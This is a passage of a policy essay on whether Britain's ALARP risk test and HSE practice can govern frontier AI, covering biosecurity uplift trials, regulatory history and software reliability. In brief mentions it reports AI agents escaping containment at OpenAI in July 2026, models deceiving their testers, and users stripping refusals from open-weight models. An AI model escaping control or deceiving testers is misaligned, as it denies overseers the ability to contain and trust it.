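Once both conditions hold, HSE constructs credible scenarios of how the hazard could cause harm and makes assumptions about their likelihood and consequences. The scenarios range from a "most likely" worst case to the worst case possible, depending on the degree of uncertainty. HSE's example is a chemical that may cause cancer. HSE assumes that exposure does cause cancer, which brings the chemical under very strict controls.

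Some invented figures show what the assumption does. A factory exposes 1,000 workers to a chemical that scientists think has a 5 per cent chance of being carcinogenic. If it is, it will kill one worker a year. Better ventilation would remove the danger for £3 million a year. With a death valued at £2 million and a disproportion factor of 10, the limits on required spending are:

- using the average: 5% × £2 million × 10 = £1 million, so the company may leave the ventilation out;
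- assuming that the chemical is carcinogenic: £2 million × 10 = £20 million, so the company must install it.

Both calculations compare cost with risk in the same way. The scenario method replaces the disputed 5 per cent with an assumption that favours safety, so it fits within ALARP. The Rio version also allows for cost, since it refers to "cost-effective" measures.

HSE may consider only the consequences of a hazard when they are particularly serious or their likelihood is very uncertain. Some people objected that the 1974 Act refers to "risks", not hazards. HSE relies on the Science Museum ruling, under which a possibility of danger is enough to count as a risk.

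HSE also rejects the idea that a company may carry on any activity simply because controls for it exist. Its main example is the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, where the nuclear reaction could speed up when the cooling water turned to steam, producing more heat and more steam. HSE wrote that its inspectors would not license such a design in Britain. Operators might have been able to manage the fault with instructions and automatic systems, but HSE wants designers to remove a hazard of that size where they can.

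For frontier AI, the closest parallel is a model with dangerous knowledge whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove its trained refusals. Under HSE's reasoning, the developer should first ask whether the model needs that knowledge. However, HSE does not claim the final say on whether a whole industry should exist. For nuclear power, it considered only the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks.

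### Good reason to fear help with biological weapons

Developers and governments have worried for years that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. There is no public record of an attack in which AI gave important help, so the case for concern rests on similar events and on theory. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had earlier tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed. A skilled person can evidently do harm this way, and a determined group may be held back by a lack of skill. The theory is that AI could supply some of the skill such a group lacks.

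Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found support for this in work done on computers. They gave difficult questions from eight sets of biosecurity tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they scored higher than experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. Nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom answered most of the written questions, and the researchers could not completely rule out cheating.

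The evidence from a real laboratory is much weaker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for an eight-week randomised trial in Massachusetts. They worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with their safety classifiers switched off.

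Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most procedures, but both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

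So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer models and better tools may help more. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do.

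The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, novices are the wrong group to base a worst case on.

The good-reason condition is probably met. HSE does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk, although it accepts that a persistent absence may be informative after a thorough search. One small trial with mid-2025 models is not a thorough search. The condition can also be met when the chance of harm is remote, so a sceptic would have to show that the account of how AI could help is implausible, and Zhang's results make that difficult.

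### Whether the risk is too uncertain to assess

An ordinary assessment would need to know how likely an attack is without AI, how much AI adds to that likelihood, and how many people would die. The laboratory trial helps only with AI's contribution. To see how far it helps, take an attack that would kill 10,000 people, with each death valued at £2 million and a disproportion factor of 10. Assume that AI multiplies the chance of an attack by the trial's central estimate or its upper limit, and that a safeguard would remove everything AI adds. The developer would have to spend up to:

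| Yearly chance of the attack without AI | If AI multiplies it by 1.4 | If AI multiplies it by 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £80 million | £320 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | £800,000 | £3.2 million |

Applying a figure for one laboratory task to a whole attack is crude, but the pattern would hold under a better method. Uncertainty about AI's contribution changes the limit fourfold, while uncertainty about the attack changes it a hundredfold. A larger trial could settle which column is right but not which row, because the row depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack and how competent they are.

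RPC's warning about weak evidence applies to the columns. Researchers can reduce that uncertainty, and a regulator could reasonably require developers to pay for a new trial whenever they release a much more capable model. Timing is also a difficulty, because the Massachusetts trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

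Two developers have already acted much as HSE describes. Zhang and colleagues note that people in Anthropic's trials were notably better at planning how to acquire biological weapons when they used Claude 4 models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, though it had not confirmed this. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, while saying it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies chose their own thresholds and safeguards, so these decisions show that the rule is workable but not that a developer would follow it when the cost was high.

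### Choosing the credible scenario

If both conditions are met, somebody has to decide which scenarios are credible, and that choice can matter more than anything else in the assessment. In one possible scenario, a biology graduate uses a model to solve laboratory problems and causes a local outbreak that kills 100 people. In another, a trained group spreads a contagious disease that kills a million. In both examples, the assumed yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the values are the same as before, and the safeguards would prevent the attack.

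| Scenario | Average harm per year | Limit on required spending |
|---|---|---|
| Local outbreak, 100 deaths | £200,000 | £2 million |
| Contagious disease, 1 million deaths | £2 billion | £20 billion |

A £1 million improvement to a filter on biology questions passes the test in both rows. A £200 million programme to check the identity and purpose of everyone who uses a model for advanced biology passes only in the second. HSE says that the scenarios should reflect what could happen in reality, and that assessors should use worse ones when uncertainty is greater. Given the evidence about biological weapons, that points towards the contagious disease, but the guidance gives no rule for how severe a scenario to assume.

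An assessor who always assumed the worst possible case would have to consider human extinction for every frontier model, which would make almost any precaution compulsory. An assessor could avoid that result by calling the scenario not credible, as with Robinson and Francis's "credible" threats. HSE at least expects decision-makers to explain their assumptions and open them to challenge, and it treats precaution as a matter of degree.

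### Precaution first and ALARP later

Some engineers treat precaution and ALARP as alternatives. Pike's (2020) thesis on offshore safety, *Can We Stop Learning Safety by Accident?*, includes an article he wrote with Faisal Khan and Paul Amyotte on when to use each. They recommend the precautionary principle where an activity could do serious harm and there is significant scientific uncertainty about the consequences or their likelihood. They recommend ALARP where people have enough experience of the activity to know how uncertain they are. They also say a company should keep monitoring the activity and move towards ALARP as its knowledge grows.

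Under this rule, a frontier developer would sort hazards by the available evidence. AI-assisted fraud is common enough to count, so the developer could estimate how much a safeguard saves. Help with biological weapons would fall under the precautionary approach. The same model could therefore come under both approaches, which is more sensible than a single verdict on AI as a whole.

Pike and his co-authors give the example of a 400-kilometre winter drive in Newfoundland. They use Canadian accident statistics to estimate the chance of a fatal collision at about 2.4 in a million, well below their limit of 1 in 10,000 for someone who must travel for work. They conclude that the risk is ALARP, then recommend winter tyres, an emergency kit and slower driving. Under HSE's test, they would have to consider those precautions before reaching that conclusion. The example is also of little help with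 scientific uncertainty, since few risks have better statistics than driving.

The article is more useful on how a company learns. Pike and his co-authors think people can learn about a new activity only by proceeding with it cautiously. That is often true of oil drilling, but proceeding is a dangerous way to learn whether a model helps with biological weapons, because the first clear evidence might be an epidemic. The Massachusetts trial offers a safer way to learn, using volunteers and a harmless virus. Canadian law leaves room for such a middle course because, according to Pike, Canadian courts have not accepted that regulators must withhold approval whenever any scientific uncertainty remains.

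### Whom the rule binds

HSE's policy on uncertainty describes how the regulator makes its own decisions, and its inspectors use the approach to evaluate risks. HSE says on its website that it would not expect "the average dutyholder" to look at the document. It publishes it for openness and because some professionals and academics find it useful.

Under the 2001 text, a company's risk assessment can also be narrower than HSE's. A company normally concentrates on its operations and on what good practice requires. It has to consider harm to society as a whole only as far as HSE has explained how in regulations or guidance. HSE's own assessments can include effects on society and hazards for which no standard exists, and HSE turns the results into good practice for companies to follow.

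This division of work weakens the argument that ALARP can already cope with AI's uncertainties. The regulator handles them best, and no British regulator has constructed scenarios for frontier models or published good practice based on such scenarios. A developer could adopt HSE's method voluntarily, but it would then choose its own worst case, and choosing a milder one would save it money.

HSE commissioned research on whether the document achieved its purpose. Rick (2004), in *Evaluation of Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, used a telephone survey, interviews and focus groups to find out how widely the document was known and how far it opened HSE's decisions to scrutiny. Rick found that it met its objectives for most readers but served some groups better than others, and recommended presenting the content in different ways for different needs. The research covered how well HSE explained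 itself and did not set out to test whether its rule on uncertainty had produced good decisions.

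## The case that flexible duties suit new technology

HSE can write good practice for a new hazard without asking Parliament for a new statute, because the 1974 Act states the result that employers must achieve and leaves the means open. This is goal-setting regulation, and its defenders think it suits AI better than detailed rules would. They also point out that the inquiry that led to the Act turned against detailed rules largely because they could not keep up with industry.

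### What the Robens Committee found wrong with detailed rules

In May 1970 the government appointed a committee of seven, chaired by Lord Robens, to review the law on safety at work. Robens also ran the National Coal Board, which had lost *Edwards* two decades earlier. At the time, about 1,000 people died at work in Britain each year.

The committee's first complaint in *Safety and Health at Work* (1972) was that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations covered different kinds of work. In England alone, five government departments and seven inspectorates administered them. Even so, about five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered, such as airports, schools and hospitals.

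Much of the law was also obsolete. Britain still had regulations from 1903 on cutting files by hand, and regulations from 1921 for a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more. The rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before modern petrochemical plants existed. Ashton (2022), in *Why Robens?*, a history for the report's fiftieth anniversary, notes that a new factory regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and that one took fifteen. At the average speed, a regulation on AI that officials had started drafting in October 2021, 13 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would come into force in October 2026.

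Detailed rules also failed to address the causes of most accidents on building sites. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents. Only 50 involved a clear breach of regulations. Most of the others came from working habits, untidy sites and human error, and the inspectors did not think more regulations would have prevented them.

The committee believed that all this law had led people to treat safety as the inspector's job. It called apathy the most important single reason for accidents and argued that the main responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

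Rules written for separate trades can also leave it unclear which rules apply. In 1969 an explosion at Dudgeons Wharf in east London killed six people while a firm was demolishing tanks that had held a flammable oil. The factory inspector who visited had been unsure whether the site counted as a factory or a construction site. He referred the question to his superior, and it was still unanswered two weeks later, when the explosion occurred. The committee did not claim that the legal doubt caused the accident. A duty on whoever creates a risk makes the question unnecessary. Under trade-specific rules, it would come up constantly with frontier models, because the same model may give medical advice, write software and control a machine.

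The committee therefore wanted a single Act that stated general duties, with codes of practice for the detail. ALARP rests on the qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is a principle of regulation but was also, according to Ashton, a political concession made to get those duties into the Act.

The committee wanted flexible codes for ordinary work, rather than a general relaxation, so that officials could concentrate strict regulation on the most serious problems. A model that might help somebody kill thousands of people would surely be one of those problems, so the committee's argument does not show that the model's developer should be free to choose safeguards unsupervised.

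### How the duty tightens without new legislation

The requirements of a flexible duty change with the facts. Suppose a workshop uses a new solvent, and an extraction system would cost £400,000 over its life. Early evidence suggests that the system would prevent £10,000 of harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, the limit on required spending is £100,000, so the workshop need not install the system. Researchers later find that the solvent damages the liver, and the estimate of harm rises to £50,000. The limit becomes £500,000, so the workshop must install the system. It would also have to do so if the price fell far enough.

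Parliament does not have to act in either case. Under detailed rules, the workers might have waited another five years for a regulation. A flexible duty would also have adapted quickly to Anthropic's classifiers, whose running costs fell sharply within a year.

The duty tightens only if somebody does the research and the duty-holder hears about it. The ruling in *Baker* also protects an average employer that follows recognised standards until knowledge of the danger spreads. Asbestos shows how slow this can be. The committee had noted 112 deaths from asbestosis in 1968, and most of the Act's duties came into force in 1975. The government banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain. Much of the exposure came before the Act, so these deaths are not a fair measure of the Act.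 But the bans suggest that ministers did not trust the general duty alone to remove a slow-acting hazard.

### How British regulators apply it to AI

HSE says that its legislation applies "regardless of the technology being used". Employers must assess the risks from any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, including the risk of cyberattack, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates this position to January 2026 and stresses that HSE does not treat AI as an exceptional category of risk. HSE hopes that AI risk will eventually stop being novel and that companies will manage it like any other risk.

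Flexible duties can let builders adopt new safety technology. A rule that required a trained signaller beside every reversing digger would prevent a builder from relying instead on a camera system that detects people and stops the machine. Under the general duty, a builder may use the camera if it controls the risk at least as well. HSE argues that goal-setting gives companies the freedom and incentive to find the cheapest effective method.

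HSE has tested this approach in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials. One explored the practical barriers to adopting safety technology in construction. Another brought regulators, construction companies and software developers together to see how digital tools could improve safety. HSE also worked with ONR and the Environment Agency on a sandbox for AI in nuclear installations.

ONR takes the same view of nuclear law, which is also mostly goal-setting. An operator that wanted to use AI in a plant would have to justify it like any other modification.

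HSE is also researching AI in plants where a major accident is possible, with support from the AI Security Institute. Chambers reported HSE's study of how the industries it regulates use AI, and found that AI's influence on industrial safety was growing and that robust methods of assurance were needed. In 2026/27 HSE plans to publish guidance on how the law applies to AI, and to study how people's performance in hazardous industries changes when they leave some of their thinking to machines.

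This work is sensible, but it mostly concerns employers that use AI. A chemical company that lets a model adjust a reactor knows the reactor and can limit what the model may do. The developer of a frontier model does not know what its customers will do with it, and most of the people at risk are outside any workplace. HSE says its role includes protecting "people and places", which might cover such a developer, but its plans for 2026/27 do not include inspecting one. The sandboxes looked at obstacles to adopting AI and did not test whether a general duty would make a developer find and control a dangerous ability in its own model.

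### A "third way" for high-risk AI

The European Parliament wanted developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", while the European Commission's phrase was "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised the Commission's phrase and suggested that ALARP could be a "third way" between the two, because risk managers already understood it and it favours precaution.

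Supporters of flexible duties favour a test of reasonableness partly because safeguards can deprive the public of benefits. A safeguard may be so expensive that it keeps a useful system off the market, or it may make the system work less well. Lowering the power of an electrosurgical tool, for example, makes it safer, but with too little power it cannot cut. The same test can also stop a project, because a developer should not release a system that is still too dangerous for its benefit after every precaution.

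Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer ALARP to an even balance because its gross disproportion test resolves doubts in favour of safety. They add that the margin required for gross disproportion may grow with the risk, which suits AI because some of its possible harms are very unlikely but extremely grave. HSE knows of no authoritative ruling that the margin should grow, so this advantage is uncertain.

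They concede that commercial developers have an interest in settling uncertainties in whichever way lowers their costs. Their example is Google, which decided in early 2023 to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in AI products because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. They allow that Google may previously have been too cautious, but they object that competition decided the new level.

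They would give a part in these judgements to regulators with political legitimacy and to the people who would bear the risk. Their support for ALARP carries over to frontier developers only if someone creates such a regulatory role, because no British regulator has it now. They were also writing about systems with an intended purpose, such as deciding who gets a job, where an assessor can identify the people likely to lose out. The EU chose the Parliament's phrase for high-risk systems, so nobody has tried ALARP there.

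### When the possible loss seems infinite

Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for deciding how far to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, whose severity seems infinite. If the severity were infinite, ALARP would require every precaution that reduced the risk at all.

A very large finite loss is easier to calculate with. Suppose extinction would kill eight billion people, with each death valued at £2 million. The loss would be £16,000 trillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to spend up to:

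| Cut in the yearly chance of extinction | Average harm prevented per year | Limit on required spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | £16 billion | £160 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £16 million | £160 million |
| 1 in a trillion | £16,000 | £160,000 |

A safeguard costing £100 million a year is compulsory in the second row but not in the third, yet nobody can tell a reduction of one in a billion from one in a trillion. The answer also depends on whether the assessor counts people who would otherwise be born later. If the assessor counted them and put their number at a thousand times the present population, the safeguard would be compulsory in every row.

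British courts do exclude fanciful risks, as in the case of the headmaster and the school steps. But when the alleged risk is extinction, a developer may owe billions unless it persuades the court that the risk is fanciful, in which case it owes nothing for that risk.

HSE's upper limit on tolerable risk may offer another escape, because it does not depend on money. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance was above 1 in 5,000. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the risk of human extinction would be intolerable above a yearly chance of about 1 in 800 billion. HSE never suggested extending the figure that far, and no developer could show that it had met such a limit.

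Withholding a model creates a further difficulty if the model might have helped prevent another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Releasing the model and withholding it then both carry a tiny chance of an unlimited loss, and multiplying probability by severity cannot show which is worse.

ALARP does help with one part of the problem, which is comparing precautions against the same catastrophe, because the severity cancels out. Suppose spending £10 million on isolating a model would cut the chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000, and spending the same sum on extra tests would cut it by 1 in 100,000. Isolation would reduce the risk ten times as much for the same money, however bad the disaster would be. A developer could therefore rank its precautions without putting a monetary value on extinction.

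Feakins and colleagues wanted ALARP to settle when to stop reducing risk, but they leave that decision to the "risk owner", who judges when the cost of going further has become grossly disproportionate. That is a fair description of how people make such decisions, but it restates the problem instead of solving it. For a frontier model, the risk owner would usually be the company that wants to sell it.

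### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

The best evidence for goal-setting comes from the offshore oil industry, which switched to it. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing from its pipework. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. The Department of Energy had been responsible for both oil production and safety, and Cullen thought its inspections were too superficial to be a useful test of safety. He found that many regulations prescribed solutions instead of objectives and had fallen behind the technology, so operators might put compliance ahead of safety. He recommended goal-setting regulations, a safety case for every installation and a transfer of responsibility for safety to HSE, but thought some detailed rules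 would still be needed. The government accepted all 106 recommendations, and the regulations on safety cases followed in 1992.

No fire or explosion on a British platform since Piper Alpha has killed people on that scale. This is encouraging, but such disasters are rare under any system. Britain had produced gas offshore for 21 years before Piper Alpha, its only disaster of this kind. If the underlying rate had stayed at one in 21 years, there would still have been about a one in six chance of no such disaster in the 38 years since. The change of rules also came with a new regulator, compulsory safety cases and heavy spending by operators, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much the flexible wording contributed.

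The government had extended the 1974 Act to offshore installations in 1977, eleven years before the explosion, so Piper Alpha's operator already had a general duty to do what was reasonably practicable. The Cullen reforms also required operators to explain in writing how they would meet that duty, and gave them a regulator independent enough to reject the explanation. Frontier AI developers in Britain are not required to write such an explanation and have no such regulator.

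### Injuries since 1974

Defenders of the 1974 Act often cite the fall in deaths at work. In 1974, 651 employees died in accidents at work in Britain. In 2024/25 the figure was 124, which is 81 per cent lower even though it includes self-employed people.

Deaths had been falling under the old detailed rules long before the Act. The Robens Committee reported that the average yearly death rate in factories fell from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s. The committee saw no clear trend within the 1960s and suspected that progress had stalled. If so, the Act may have restarted it, but ten years is a short period to judge from.

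The economy changed too. Suppose a country has 200,000 miners and 800,000 office workers, and each year 30 in every 100,000 miners and one in every 100,000 office workers die at work, a total of 68 deaths. If 180,000 of the miners move to office jobs, deaths fall to about 16 a year, although no mine or office has become safer. Britain had already lost much of its heavy industry when its last deep coal mine closed in 2015.

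The United States offers a rough comparison, because its safety regulator relies far more on detailed standards. Workplace deaths there fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to about 15 a day in 2023 while the workforce roughly doubled, so the rate per worker fell by about 80 per cent. The two countries count deaths differently, but a large improvement evidently does not require a flexible duty.

The British record is therefore consistent with the defenders' case but does not prove it. The record also mostly concerns familiar dangers. When the committee was working, about four-fifths of reported factory accidents came from causes such as lifting, falling and being struck by objects. A decline in such accidents is weak evidence of how well a general duty controls a new hazard.

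### Shared interests, capable firms and workers with a voice

Many people thought the Robens Committee was naive. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) had told it that safety would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. Neil Kinnock, a Labour MP who later led his party, mocked the committee's philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety", though he later supported the bill. In a speech recorded in Hansard (1973), an MP accepted much of the committee's analysis but said that anyone who had worked in a steelworks for a fortnight could have supplied it in ten minutes.

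Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, sets the inquiry in the context of 1960s worries about the economy and industrial relations. Ashton quotes his finding that the committee quickly dismissed the TUC's request for more inspectors and larger fines. Robens was a controversial choice as chairman. In 1966 a Coal Board tip had collapsed onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people, most of them children, and the official inquiry into the disaster criticised his conduct afterwards.

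The committee's case for self-regulation depended on a belief that employers and workers have a "greater natural identity of interest" in safety than in most other matters. Critics replied that managers gain from faster production while workers suffer the injuries. The interests of AI developers and the public partly overlap, since a catastrophe could kill a developer's staff along with everyone else, and a scandal would harm its business. But when a stranger uses a model for fraud or a cyberattack, the loss falls mostly on people with no connection to the company. A developer that delays a release bears the cost itself and may lose customers to a rival, as Google feared.

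The committee also assumed that firms could work out good precautions. Most of its examples of good practice came from large companies such as Esso and British Steel, and the general duties have always suited large companies better than small workshops. Like those companies, frontier developers have money and skilled staff, and they know their models better than any inspector could. But money and skill do not guarantee a capable organisation. In July 2026 OpenAI had evidence that its agents were escaping and still failed to stop them in time. For some hazards, such as a model that deceives its testers, the knowledge that the committee expected firms to apply does not exist yet.

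Workers were supposed to provide an internal check. Barrett and James (1981), in *How Real is Worker Involvement in Health and Safety?*, explain that the committee considered workers' co-operation extremely important. It noted that by 1969 joint safety committees covered nearly 70 per cent of the workforce in factories with more than 50 employees. According to Sirrs, these committees spread after a minister threatened in 1966 to make them compulsory. Recognised trade unions gained the right to appoint safety representatives in 1977, which went further than the committee had proposed. Fewer than a quarter of British employees now belong to a union. Brodie (2025), in *Work and Health*, praises a recent book for its account of the system's "stark deficiencies" half a century after the report.

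The public has no such representatives inside an AI company. If a criminal uses a model to empty someone's bank account, the victim will have had no chance to join the developer's safety committee or report a near miss. The developer's staff can speak up, and Californian and EU law protects some who do, but they answer to the company's managers and may own shares in it. This assumption fits AI worse than the committee's other assumptions do.

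Enforcement was meant to make up for some of these weaknesses. The committee found criminal prosecution slow and ill-suited to most breaches, so it proposed improvement notices, which order an employer to fix a problem, and prohibition notices, which can stop the work. It kept prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences. *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018), a lawyer's evidence to an Australian inquiry into wage theft, cited the committee for the principle that self-regulation must be backed by deterrence. Parliament put both kinds of notice into the 1974 Act, and HSE inspectors use them on factories and building sites. Neither the reach of section 3 nor the lawfulness of using a notice to stop a training run has been tested.

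## Whether the test works without a measured risk: software and autonomous systems

Critics of ALARP for AI say that a company cannot weigh a precaution against a risk that nobody can measure. Engineers who write software for aircraft, trains and nuclear reactors have had this problem for decades, and in Britain they have still had to show that the risk was ALARP. They found ways to apply the test without knowing how often their software would fail, but most of these depend on the software having a narrow, well-defined job.

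### Why nobody knows how often software will fail

Software does not wear out like a pump, whose failure rate an engineer can estimate from records of thousands of other pumps. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explain that a program's faults are there from the start, and that its failures look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random. A spare copy of the program does not help, because it has the same faults.

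Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also argue, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, that software can rarely be tested with a safety margin. If a beam holds twice its normal load, an engineer can infer that it will carry the normal load safely. But software that withstands much heavier use can still fail on one unusual combination of inputs.

Even software that works as its designers specified can kill people. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software departed from its specification. Where software contributed to a crash, the mistakes came earlier, when people decided what the software should do. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor received false readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The designers had not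 dealt properly with the chance that the sensor would fail.

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but that its software did not allow for pedestrians outside marked crossings. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. An assessor applying ALARP could have asked, without knowing the car's failure rate, whether the saving in wages justified removing the second person.

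### What testing can show

Suppose a program completes *n* trials without failing. If its true chance of failure per trial were *p*, the probability of that result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

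Regulators expect an airliner's critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flying hours. To show this by testing, an engineer would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli took a stricter requirement, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated that a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

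Littlewood and Strigini show that the requirement is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it exactly would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a self-driving fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Britain's roads are safer, with about 1,600 deaths in some 330 billion miles a year, so the fleet would have to drive roughly 600 million miles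 here without a death.

Testing works much better for common harms. Americans report 77 injuries per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet could demonstrate that it matches that rate by driving just under four million miles without an injury.

Repairing the program after each failure does not solve the problem. The worst faults tend to appear first, and those that remain are rarer and harder to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, engineers needed nearly 12 times as much testing to make the average time between failures 3.7 times as long. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the developer cannot be sure that the earlier testing still applies. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the repairs of one experimental program. It implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take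 340,000 years.

### Applying ALARP with an upper bound

An engineer can put the upper bound into the ALARP formula in place of the failure rate that nobody knows. Suppose a chemical plant relies on software to shut it down in an emergency, which happens about three times in the plant's 30-year life. If the software fails, the accident costs £100 million. A separate mechanical trip would cost £1 million and prevent nearly all of that harm. With a disproportion factor of 10:

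| Simulated emergencies without a failure | Upper bound on the chance of failure | Harm prevented, at the bound | Limit on required spending | Must the company fit the trip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | £3 million | £30 million | Yes |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £300,000 | £3 million | Yes |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | £30,000 | £300,000 | No |

The test gives an answer on every row even though the company never learns how often the software fails, which is a good reply to the claim that ALARP needs a measured risk. The reply works because the plant calls on the software only a few times and the engineers can describe the emergencies well enough to simulate them. That description would also have to be correct, since 30,000 simulations of the wrong emergencies would not show how the software handles the real ones.

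Another advantage of the trip over more testing is that it does not share the software's faults. Sizewell B has a computerised shutdown system and a second, simpler one that uses no software. Some engineers have tried to get similar protection by having separate teams write two programs for the same job. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helps much less than one would expect, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If the failures were unrelated, both programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but here they do so once in 10,000.

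Other writers later credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can claim for software, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), denied this. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing the company can afford. The follow-up also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

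### Integrity levels

Where testing cannot show that a system meets the required failure rate, engineers use integrity levels. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four. Suppose a plant would have a serious accident every ten years without protection, and the company wants no more than one in 50,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which puts it at level 3. For each level, the standard lists practices that engineers should follow, such as independent review and particular coding and testing methods. These practices become more rigorous as the level rises.

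Weaver, McDermid and Kelly note in *Software Safety Arguments* that companies show software is fit for use mainly by appealing to such standards. This makes ALARP much easier to apply, because the standard serves as good practice. But meeting the standard shows only that the company worked carefully, and doesn't establish that the software fails less than once in 5,000 demands.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety integrity level, but also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation had the same problem with the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988 and depended on computers to fly. *Design for Validation* quotes an official at the British regulator that certified the aircraft, admitting that the regulator could not fully verify the software.

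In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that engineers who rely on IEC 61508 still could not agree what a safety integrity level shows about a finished system. They thought the practices reasonable in principle but found little hard evidence of how much the practices help. Their earlier paper explains why a good record with a method proves less than it seems to. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program all *n* times it was used, and we had no prior view of its chance of success, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten straight successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next program will fall short. For most methods, nobody has collected even that much evidence.

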